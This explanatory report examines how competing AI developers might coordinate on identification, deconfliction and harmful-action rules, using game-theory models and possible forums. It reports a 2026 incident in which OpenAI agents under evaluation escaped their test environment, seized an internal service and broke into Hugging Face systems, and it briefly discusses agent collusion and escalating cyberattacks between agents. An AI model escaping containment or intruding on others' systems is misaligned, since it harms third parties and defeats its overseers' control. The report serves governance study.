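# Coordination between competing AI developers in safety-critical deployments

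## What rival developers have to agree on

Competing AI developers increasingly deploy their systems in the same places. Robotaxis from several firms drive the same streets, and software agents from several firms act on the same websites and company networks. Each system has to deal with others that its maker did not design, cannot examine and does not control. Coordination between competing developers means trying to agree in advance on how these systems will behave toward one another, and it matters most where a mistake can kill someone.

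A *shared setting* is a physical or digital space where systems from different developers can affect one another. A *safety-critical system* is one whose failure or misjudgment can cause death, injury or serious damage. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions on its own, such as running code, using websites or steering a machine. The *developer* builds a system and the *operator* runs it. A robotaxi company may be both, while a hospital usually runs systems built by others.

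Rivals in a shared setting need to agree on three things. An *identification rule* is an agreed way for a system to show what it is, who answers for it and what it is authorised to do. *Deconfliction* means arranging actions so that independently run systems do not collide, interfere or attack each other by mistake. A *harmful-action criterion* is an agreed test of whether an action or choice of target is forbidden, or whether somebody must stop it or report it. Deconfliction can work without identification, since a right-of-way rule can keep two vehicles apart even when neither one's software has any record of who made the other. With an identification rule, an injured party knows whom to contact, but the rule prevents little by itself. On-call engineers need a harmful-action criterion because an alert usually arrives before anyone has worked out what the system is doing.

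### Air, road, hospital, network

Civil aviation already has agreements that let separate systems work together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, gives the example of a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization set a framework that lets both sides work across the border.

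In October 2026, three robotaxis blocked a narrow street in Austin, Texas, that had parked cars on both sides. The Chinese-language World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") describes a bystander's video of the incident. A Tesla Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car, and a Waymo had taken the open lane and met a Zoox coming the other way. The Zoox reversed bit by bit until a parked car blocked it, and the Waymo kept closing in even though there was room to pass by then. The street was still blocked when the video ended. In *First Robotaxi Triell*, Herger (2026) attributes such encounters to developers having trained the cars for erratic human drivers, while other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

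In a hypothetical hospital case, one firm's prescribing agent sends a dose order to another firm's infusion pump with a field marked "authorised". The first firm uses that word for an order that has passed an automatic check, and the second uses it for an order that a doctor has signed. The pump delivers the drug although no doctor has seen the order, and both products have worked as designed. Reid and colleagues call this fault semantic divergence and give "authorised" as an example of a field where it can occur. They class the resulting failure as silent, since each agent acts on its own reading and nothing flags the mismatch.

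The hard part on a computer network is telling an error or a permitted test from an attack. In 2025, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described how two states' cybersecurity agents, one built to attack and one to defend, might each learn that aggression works best and end up trading escalating cyberattacks. A milder version could occur between companies if one firm's agent probes a system with its owner's permission and another firm's security agent treats the probing as an intrusion and retaliates.

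### Limited inspection and contested standards

Agreements between rivals are harder to write than rules inside one company. One reason is *limited inspection*, meaning that rivals may see only part of each other's systems, logs or tests. Reid and colleagues write that a firm cannot look into the design, configuration or running state of another firm's agents, and that each firm's logs and monitoring stay separate unless somebody builds a way to join them. They add that once an agent's action has crossed into another organisation, the firm behind it cannot undo it alone. It needs the other firm's help, a contract or a court, all of which work at human speed.

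The other constraint is that firms disagree about the standards. Agreeing on a shared vocabulary is easier than agreeing on how much room a vehicle must leave or how much probing of a network counts as an attack. Firms differ on these questions partly for honest technical reasons and partly because a rule that suits one firm's product may force another to redesign its own. After an accident, each side can claim that its agent acted correctly, so Reid and colleagues recommend that the agreement specify in advance whose interpretation of the terms will count.

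Rival developers usually don't fully agree on a safety standard and can't fully inspect each other's systems, so they can't settle a dispute about whether a system is safe by examining it together. Each constraint makes the other harder to manage. Firms that agreed completely on a standard could rely on simple external tests, while firms with full access to each other's systems could at least argue over the same evidence.

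### Why one firm's safety work cannot finish the job

A developer can test its own system thoroughly and still leave this kind of risk in place, because the risk comes from the combination of systems. In Austin, the Zoox backed up, as a careful driver would, but the street stayed blocked. Reid and colleagues claim that some failures do not break down into faults of individual agents, so fixing agents one at a time cannot remove them.

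If *n* developers each have a system in one setting, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of systems can interact, which is three pairs for three developers and 45 for ten. Each firm is part of only *n* − 1 of those pairs and sees only its own side of each. When a developer updates its software, it changes every pair it belongs to, and the other firms may not hear about the update.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) sorts the failures between agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The jam in Austin was miscoordination, since nothing suggests that the three cars had opposed aims. The cybersecurity spiral would be conflict. Collusion is when agents cooperate in ways that people do not want. An agreement between developers could conceivably make it easier by giving rival systems more ways to signal to each other.

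The obvious remedy would be to test agents together, but SIPRI found in 2025 that no framework required AI laboratories to test their agents against one another, or even enabled them to. *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation that grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, listed such tests as still to be developed. It also called for standard identifiers for agents, continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability rules and insurance.

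Most of the evidence for this general case is argument and invented scenarios. SIPRI's strongest real precedent is the flash crash of 2010, when interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost roughly $1 trillion. Reid and colleagues also concede that many of the failures they study start as one agent's fault, which then spreads or grows through contact with other agents. So a firm's own safety work probably removes a good share of the danger, but it cannot remove the rest, and no firm can measure how much remains.

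How far a firm's controls reach depends on who governs the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where one organisation governs every agent, settings where several organisations accept a common framework (federated governance), and open environments with no central authority, where strangers distrust each other by default. Rival AI developers often meet in open environments. An agreement between them is an attempt to bring these encounters under a common framework before something goes wrong.

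### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs an online repository for AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. The case is an imperfect example of rivals' systems colliding, since one side was simply the victim. But both companies published dates, which show how long two well-equipped firms took to find out that they were investigating the same event. The timeline below is based mainly on the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

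| Date (2026) | Event | Missing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advise that the run need not stop. | Harmful-action criterion |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service. It shuts the service down, adds protections and resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July. | Harmful-action criterion |
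| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. | Deconfliction |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system. It does not know which model drove it. | Identification |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach touched OpenAI's data. | Identification |
| 19 July | At 12:03 UTC a tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own systems. Nothing yet links this to Hugging Face. | Identification |
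| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to replace stolen credentials it has found. The two firms discover the link. | Identification |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its own models in public. | Harmful-action criterion, for when to report and to whom |

Accounts differ on the date of first contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives 17 July, following the later written report. 17 July is the better date to use, but the difference matters little because on either day OpenAI was asking as a possible victim.

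OpenAI's statement of 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026) is accurate only for the alert of 19 July, which concerned OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later, and that connection depended on what Hugging Face knew. As late as 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed when OpenAI made this connection as an open question. The August report dates it to 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

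Each firm held half of the evidence, and they combined it almost by luck. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and it told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. By 16 July, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to study but could not tell whether the model behind them was a commercial one that somebody had tricked or an open one that anybody can download.

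An identification rule would have helped only if it did not depend on the agents' good conduct, because agents that had already got past their limits could not be relied on to label themselves honestly. The server name served as a label because it belonged to OpenAI's equipment. If Hugging Face's investigators had the name before 20 July, a rule telling them whom to call could have saved days. Without such a rule, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and the unknown intruder turned out to be software belonging to one of its own customers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted on 21 July that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint.

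Deconfliction would have helped least of the three remedies in this case. The test agents were already ignoring limits, so they would likely have ignored a rule against entering other companies' production systems. A *contact line*, a staffed channel through which operators can reach each other during an incident, might have helped more, but only once Hugging Face knew which operator to contact.

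The lack of an agreed criterion for escalation was the earliest failure and perhaps the most damaging. Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff reviewed the evaluation and judged that it could continue. This was one of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has since begun writing triggers for escalation, covering attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumvention of another company's security controls. These internal thresholds provide for notice to affected outsiders "where appropriate", and OpenAI decides what is appropriate. An agreed criterion would settle when notice is due for every firm that signed it. It could also cover related cases, such as commercial models refusing to help Hugging Face's defenders analyse the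 attack.

Better containment at OpenAI would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards it uses in its products, and it later found that its production set-up can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation more than a hundredfold. But Hugging Face had no way to check OpenAI's precautions beforehand, and on 16 July it needed to know who was responsible.

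### The order of the work

Rival developers first have to identify which of their systems interact and where a bad interaction could do serious harm. They then need a forum, since competition law limits what competitors may settle among themselves. One candidate is a *self-regulatory organisation*, an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a public regulator. Next, the developers have to agree on rules for identification, deconfliction and harmful actions, and then on a way to settle disputes over what the rules should say or how to interpret them. Finally, they need a way to check compliance. When inspection is limited, this relies on *conformance tests*, which show whether a system behaves at its interface as the agreement requires without examining its internals.

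Firms need not follow this order strictly. Operators can set up a contact line before they agree on standards, since it takes little more than telephone numbers and people to answer them. Drafters need to consider how compliance will be checked as they write the rules, because a rival can rely very little on a rule that no outsider can test.

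## Which interactions need an agreement, and when rivals will keep it

Most pairs of rival systems need no agreement. One firm's tax-filing agent will never interact with another firm's warehouse robot, and if two shopping agents interfere with each other on a website, the result is a lost sale. Competitors have little time and patience for negotiating, so the first step is to find the few pairs whose interactions could kill someone.

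### Listing the interactions

Operators in a shared setting can begin by listing every kind of system that runs there and every pair that can interact. Some pairs interact only through a third party's equipment, such as two prescribing agents that write to the same patient record. For each pair, operators estimate how bad the worst plausible encounter would be, how long anyone would have to react once it began, and whether either side would notice. The entries below are rough judgments about hypothetical pairs, and a real list would need local numbers.

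| Pair | Worst plausible harm | Time to react | Would either side notice? | Smallest useful agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms' robotaxis on a narrow street | Collision, or a blocked ambulance | Seconds for a collision, minutes for a jam | Yes | One rule on which car backs up |
| Two firms' delivery drones near a hospital | Wreckage falling on people | About ten seconds | A collision, yes; a near miss, often not | Position signals and a minimum distance |
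| Prescribing agent and infusion pump | Fatal overdose | Minutes to hours | Perhaps only when the patient gets worse | One shared meaning for "authorised" |
| One firm's permitted probing agent and another's security agent | Outage of a service that hospitals rely on | Seconds for the agents, hours for staff | One side sees an intruder but not whose | An identification rule and a contact line |
| Two shopping agents | A lost sale | Irrelevant | Yes | None |

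The time available to react largely determines which remedies can work. Two cars approaching each other, each at 50 km/h, close a 100-metre gap in under four seconds, so a contact line cannot help them and any rule must already be in both cars' software. A wrong drug dose may run for an hour, which gives a nurse time to phone someone.

A harmful interaction is more likely to recur if nobody notices it. A crash in the street brings investigators, but two drones that miss each other by a metre may have another near miss the next week. So a moderately dangerous interaction that neither operator can observe may deserve a higher place on the list than a more dangerous one that leaves wreckage.

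Operators can also remove the need for an agreement between some pairs of systems by keeping them apart. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that agents trade with one another inside controlled markets, cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. That works for software agents that can do their job inside such a market, but not for robotaxis, which have to share the street.

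A list of pairs will miss some dangers. Tomašev and colleagues describe a financial report that one agent assembles from the work of three others, which search for news, read company filings and run the analysis. If a wrong figure passes down such a chain, each handover between two agents may still look correct. The list therefore needs a few extra rows for long chains and for large groups of identical systems.

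The operators then look for the smallest agreement that covers the worst pairs. Suppose five firms share a city, making ten pairs, but only three of the firms fly drones. If drone encounters are the deadliest, an agreement among those three on minimum distance covers the three worst pairs without involving the other seven. A broader agreement would give some firms more reasons to refuse and bring competitors closer to discussing things that competition law forbids.

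A small agreement isn't always the easiest to sign, though. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that a standing forum can group several issues, so that a firm that loses on one gains on another. The firm with the fastest drones may never sign an agreement that only sets a minimum distance, if that rule burdens no other firm. The useful target is the smallest package that every necessary member would accept.

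### How many encounters an agreement reaches

An agreement that applies only between members' systems covers a smaller share of encounters than the members' share of traffic. If members run a share *m* of the traffic and encounters are random, the chance that both systems in an encounter belong to members is *m*².

| Members' share of traffic | Both are members | Exactly one is | Neither is |
|---|---|---|---|
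| 70% | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

When members carry 70% of the traffic, slightly more than half of all encounters fall outside the agreement. To cover 90% of encounters, members need about 95% of the traffic. The last few firms to join therefore matter more than their size suggests, and they may know this when they negotiate.

Even the 49% figure overstates the agreement's reach, because it includes encounters between two vehicles of the same firm, which don't need an agreement. Suppose two members each run 35% of the traffic and one outsider runs 30%. Then 24.5% of encounters are between the two members and 66.5% are between different firms, so the agreement covers about 37% of encounters between rivals.

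Real encounters depend on which districts firms launch in and which brands hospitals buy, so two members may meet constantly in one city and never in another. Operators who have logs should count meetings and weight them by harm, since an agreement covering a minority of encounters could still cover most of the dangerous ones.

The design of a rule matters as much as how many developers adopt it. A rule that works when only one side follows it, such as stopping when the other vehicle behaves strangely, helps in every encounter that involves at least one member's vehicle. If members operate 70% of vehicles, that is 91% of encounters. A rule that needs a reply from the other system helps only when both vehicles belong to members, which is 49% of encounters. Where reaction time is short and some developers have not joined, drafters should prefer rules that one vehicle can follow alone.

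### Rules that keep themselves and rules that tempt

Whether members will keep a rule depends on what each would gain by breaking it. In a *pure coordination game*, neither side gains by breaking it. For example, two robotaxi firms have to settle which car backs up when their vehicles meet on a narrow hill, and both care only that they follow the same rule. Each cell gives firm A's payoff, then firm B's, on an arbitrary scale.

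| | B: the uphill car backs up | B: the downhill car backs up |
|---|---|---|
| **A: the uphill car backs up** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A: the downhill car backs up** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Once both firms have adopted a rule, a firm that switches alone lowers its own payoff from 3 to 0, so nobody has to police the rule. Torges calls such agreements generally self-enforcing, because a firm that departs from one harms itself as well as its rival.

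In a *prisoner's dilemma*, both sides have an incentive to break an agreement. Suppose two firms agree that their cars will leave wide gaps in traffic. A firm that secretly shortens its gaps gets faster trips, while its rival's cars keep losing their place.

| | B keeps wide gaps | B trims its gaps |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps wide gaps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A trims its gaps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by trimming. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B does not trim, and 1 instead of 0 if B does. The same holds for B, so both trim and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither trimmed. Economists label these payoffs *T* for the temptation to cheat (5), *R* for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), *P* for the punishment of mutual cheating (1) and *S* for the sucker's payoff of cooperating alone (0).

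Between these two lies the *stag hunt*, in which a firm prefers to cooperate if it is sure that others will. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on strategic dilemmas, matches standard-setting with coordination games, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and capability races with the prisoner's dilemma. This matching is a judgment, not a measurement, but drafters can use it to ask what a firm would gain by breaking each rule while its rival kept it. If the firm would gain nothing, publishing the rule may be enough; otherwise, the agreement needs a way to catch breaches.

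One rule can raise both problems. The firms may not care which car backs up until one of them learns that its cars mostly drive downhill, and then they have to bargain over the standard.

### When a breach may go unseen

Rivals in a shared setting interact repeatedly, which can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value a firm places on the next round relative to this one. A patient firm that expects to stay in the market has a δ close to 1. Suppose the rival notices a breach with probability *q* and responds by cheating forever. If it misses the breach, it keeps cooperating.

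A firm that always cooperates earns *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cheats once earns *T* now. With probability *q* it then gets *P* forever, and with probability 1 − *q* it returns to *R*. Cooperation is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ[*qP* + (1 − *q*)*R*]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/((*T* − *R*) + *q*(*R* − *P*)).

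With the payoffs from the gap example, the required δ is 2/(2 + 2*q*). If the rival always notices a breach, the firms keep the agreement at any δ of 0.5 or more. If it notices one breach in five, they need a δ of at least 0.83. The condition is the same if a firm cheats in every round instead of once. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain compliance with a contract when both always learn of a breach.

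A larger temptation to cheat raises the required δ, as poorer detection does. Raising *T* from 5 to 13 makes the gain from cheating five times as large, and the required δ rises to 0.83 even if the rival sees everything. So rivals can keep a rule under weak monitoring if they would gain little by breaking it, but a rule that is more tempting to break needs monitoring that rivals with limited inspection may struggle to provide.

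The formula also assumes that payoffs stay the same, that no firm knows which round is the last, and that retaliation is permanent. In traffic, if firm B shortens its gaps, firm A would retaliate by shortening its own, which endangers passengers and pedestrians. An agreement can replace that threat with a fine, suspension from shared data or expulsion, provided firm B would lose about as much as it would from retaliation.

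The assumption most likely to fail is that nobody ever raises a false alarm. Suppose a firm believes it has seen a breach with probability *f* in rounds when nothing happened, and let *q* be the chance of an alarm when a breach did happen. With permanent retaliation, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/((1 − *f*)(*T* − *R*) + (*q* − *f*)(*R* − *P*)).

At *q* = 0.2, a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the required δ from 0.83 to 0.91. A 10% rate raises it to 1, so no degree of patience is enough to sustain the agreement. Even if every firm cooperates, a 5% rate ends the agreement after 20 rounds on average.

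*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot see one another's output, only a market price that also moves with demand. Members restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then compete normally for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. No member cheats in this equilibrium, but weak demand still sets off repeated price wars. Members know that demand caused the low price, but they compete anyway because each would have an incentive to cheat if low prices went unpunished.

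Retaliation of fixed length suits a safety agreement better than permanent retaliation, because it lets the firms recover from a mistake. With the payoffs used here, six rounds of retaliation are enough to make cheating unprofitable if δ = 0.95, one breach in five is detected and false alarms are negligible. Firms that share streets may also be able to punish only the cheater, because a badly driven robotaxi usually displays its owner's name. The cartel's members cannot do this because they cannot tell who cheated.

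However, people do not necessarily resume cooperating after a set period of punishment. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports a laboratory test of this theory in which monitoring was a key factor in sustaining cooperation, but permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones. Negotiators would do well to specify the length of a penalty in the agreement, before a dispute arises.

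A firm can also wait for better evidence before it retaliates, though this slows its response to real breaches. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical tests that keep the risk of a false alarm under a chosen limit however long the game runs, and still detect harmful deviations in a finite expected time. Other ways to raise *q*, such as outside audits, fall under compliance.

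### Mostly coordination, or mostly a race?

Nobody has measured the payoffs AI developers face, and researchers disagree about whether safety is mostly a coordination problem or mostly a race. If it is mostly a coordination problem, firms need to do little more than meet and publish a standard. In a race they also need monitoring, because without it the standard will fail as soon as it becomes expensive to follow.

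Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the economic case for the gloomier view. Preparing for failures benefits many parties, but the cost falls on whoever slows development or pays for standby staff, so each firm has a reason to let others do it. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which investment in avoiding catastrophe collapsed when players did not know where the threshold lay, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI developers don't know their threshold either. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that developers may have some profit motive for safety, but warns that fierce competition could distort how they weigh costs and benefits.

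But a change in payoffs can change the game. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write mainly about states racing to build AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They start with the race as its participants see it, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of catastrophic risk, and for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint, so neither side is tempted to race if the other holds back.

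They ask readers to rely on the order of the numbers, not their size. Even so, when the rival notices one breach in five, the δ required by the repeated-game formula falls from 0.83 with the original payoffs to 0.71 after the first cut and 0 after the second. Restraint is still not safe under their final table, because a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing. They reply that no rival is certain to race regardless of what the firm does, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

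*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a harsher game. In a single round, two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each, while two safe players earn 1 each, so they gain nothing in that round by agreeing to be safe. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two safe players expect 59 points, and two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety is better only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. In the experiment, falling behind led players to develop unsafely. This matters for any agreement between unequal firms, since the firm in second place may be the first to cut corners.

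*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most careful model of the dispute. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. The result depends on the *effective hazard*, a single disaster rate that summarizes how dangerous racing is.

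- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level with safety cannot sustain a steady shared pace, because either would gain by racing.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still stable and permanent racing is not.

In the illustration, the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9, so the firms could settle into either racing or slowing down. A leader that slows down against a rival who always races scores 0.3396, against 0.3448 for racing at once. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would prefer the outcome in which they slow down. When the hazard is between the two limits, each firm therefore needs to trust that the other will slow down.

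Slow detection makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that rivals see a model only when its maker deploys it, after a lag *L*. A firm that breaks the pace then gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone can respond. If the highest possible hazard stays below (1 − *g*)α, pacing lasts only if the lag is shorter than a critical value. If the hazard is low enough, pacing fails however open the firms are. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where stopping is irreversible, firms facing high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring leaves each waiting for the other to stop first.

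Events since September 2026 partly support both sides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, whatever rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to follow and, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. If racing were always more profitable, whatever rivals did, Anthropic would have had no commercial reason to pause alone.

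But the pause was partial, since smaller research continued, and Amodei argued that only a law could secure wide compliance. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the first essay, although the leading developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It also reports an objection from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, that large firms want rules they can afford and startups cannot. That motive would explain the firms' calls for regulation even if they did not fear a race.

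According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. Firms in a pure coordination game would have little use for auditors, which suggests that the signatories, or the government, expect some temptation to cheat.

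All of this concerns how fast firms build models. The temptation to break an agreement is probably weaker in many encounters between deployed systems. A shared meaning for "authorised" and a rule on which car backs up are close to pure coordination. Wide gaps between cars, limits on probing other firms' networks and prompt reports of embarrassing incidents put the firm that obeys at a disadvantage, so they belong with the dilemmas. Most of the rules on the list may well be coordination rules, but rivals are likely to break the ones that put them at a disadvantage, and the race view is the safer basis for drafting those.

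### Why developers might have to settle it before their systems do

Torges argues that developers should not rely on sufficiently capable AI systems to work out a deal themselves when they meet. The essay is about future AI powerful enough to transform society, where a failed negotiation could cause a war, but the reasoning applies to smaller conflicts too.

Two sides with good intentions can still fail to reach a deal. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to one. Torges identifies two obstacles to agreement that intelligence alone does not remove. Two agents who both want an agreement may apply different standards of fairness, so that one makes an offer the other has committed to refuse. They may also start from different assumptions about each other, so that one makes a sincere threat and the other takes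 it for a bluff.

Separate development makes such mismatches more likely, because a system learns to deal with the partners it encounters in training. Torges compares this with human upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of some money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually lay between 42% and 48%, while across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. A related finding is that people from different cultures cooperate less with each other, but Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers would also explain it.

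Agents that noticed the mismatch would have to agree on a way to resolve it. Each possible method favours one of them, so they would be bargaining again with the same mismatch. Torges thinks today's developers are better placed, because they know a conflict would be terrible but cannot tell which arrangement will favour their own systems. With little reason to compete over shares, they face something close to a pure coordination problem, which talk alone can often solve.

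Torges answers several objections. Everyone would exploit an agent that accepted every offer, and no developer would sell one. Two agents could fight a limited conflict and then resume bargaining, but powerful weapons or irrevocable commitments might make that impossible. Torges grants that reasonable agents might reach a common standard of fairness through deliberation, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such agents.

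Trial and error is a more serious alternative for today's systems. Torges concedes that firms might adjust their products after they interact badly, until they work together, without discussing it. Robotaxi firms could plausibly do this after enough blocked streets, because a jam does little harm and is easy to notice. Trial and error is a worse way to learn to prevent fatal overdoses and attacks on hospital networks, particularly when nobody notices the cause.

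The claim about ignorance is also weaker for narrow rules. A robotaxi firm knows, or can soon calculate, what a wider gap would cost its fleet, so it enters negotiations with a preference. Torges's own model predicts agreement with confidence only when one developer moves first and the others adapt. When firms choose at the same time, they may fail to coordinate, and when they release version after version, each may hold out, hoping the other will give way.

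Torges suggests tournaments in which different developers' systems interact during training or before release. A requirement to test each new system against those already deployed would go further, since later developers would have to adapt their systems to earlier ones. It would also reward the firm that deploys first, which Torges acknowledges could intensify the race.

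## Choosing a forum that competition law allows

Two robotaxi firms that want a rule on which car backs up need a forum in which to write it. Because they are competitors, competition law restricts what they may agree on, even when they mean well. The forum they choose affects how soon they have a rule, which firms it binds, what happens to a firm that breaks it, and how likely the firms are to be sued.

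### Five kinds of forum

The ratings below are rough judgments, and real bodies often mix the types.

| Forum | Speed | Coverage | Enforcement | Independence from the firms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral contract | Weeks | Two firms | Courts or an arbitrator | None in drafting | OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests of each other's models |
| Industry consortium | Months | Whoever joins | Loss of membership at most | Low | Frontier Model Forum |
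| Open standards body | Often years | Anyone who adopts the standard | None of its own | Fairly high | Internet Engineering Task Force |
| Self-regulatory organisation | A year or more to set up, then months per rule | Every firm, if the law makes membership compulsory | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Depends on the regulator above it | FINRA |
| Government rule | Years, sometimes less after a disaster | Every firm in the jurisdiction | Legal penalties | High | California's SB 53 |

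A bilateral contract is quick to agree, and a court will enforce it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* favours direct deals between labs because they allow binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise. But every pair of firms needs its own contract, and if each contract defines "authorised" in its own way, a hospital that buys from several firms still has to deal with several definitions.

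A consortium replaces those contracts with a single membership. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary arrangement for members to share information. The members have published very little about how the arrangement works, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever changed what a member did.

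Open standards bodies let outsiders take part. For example, anyone can join the mailing lists of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the protocols behind web and email traffic. Openness makes it harder for incumbents to write a rule that suits only them, but it also slows the work. Version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, took about four years. The task force cannot punish a firm for ignoring a standard, but this hardly matters for a message format, because a firm that ignores the format mostly just loses its own ability to exchange messages with others.

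Government rules apply even to firms that would never volunteer. California passed SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025 and was still deciding how to implement it a year later (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate, after OpenAI agents got into a government health website. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the plan includes independent evaluation, rapid reporting of incidents and a new regulator that can seek "significant penalties". The government has not published a draft bill or a start date.

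The White House Accord and the Paris Call, both from the autumn of 2026, are pledges with few institutions to carry them out. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control over frontier models, the most capable ones: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the accord could become a forum. It creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), predicted that the companies would police each other.

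On 3 December the signatories promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. These controls apply to each company's own models. The commitment most relevant to encounters between rivals' systems is that models should not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

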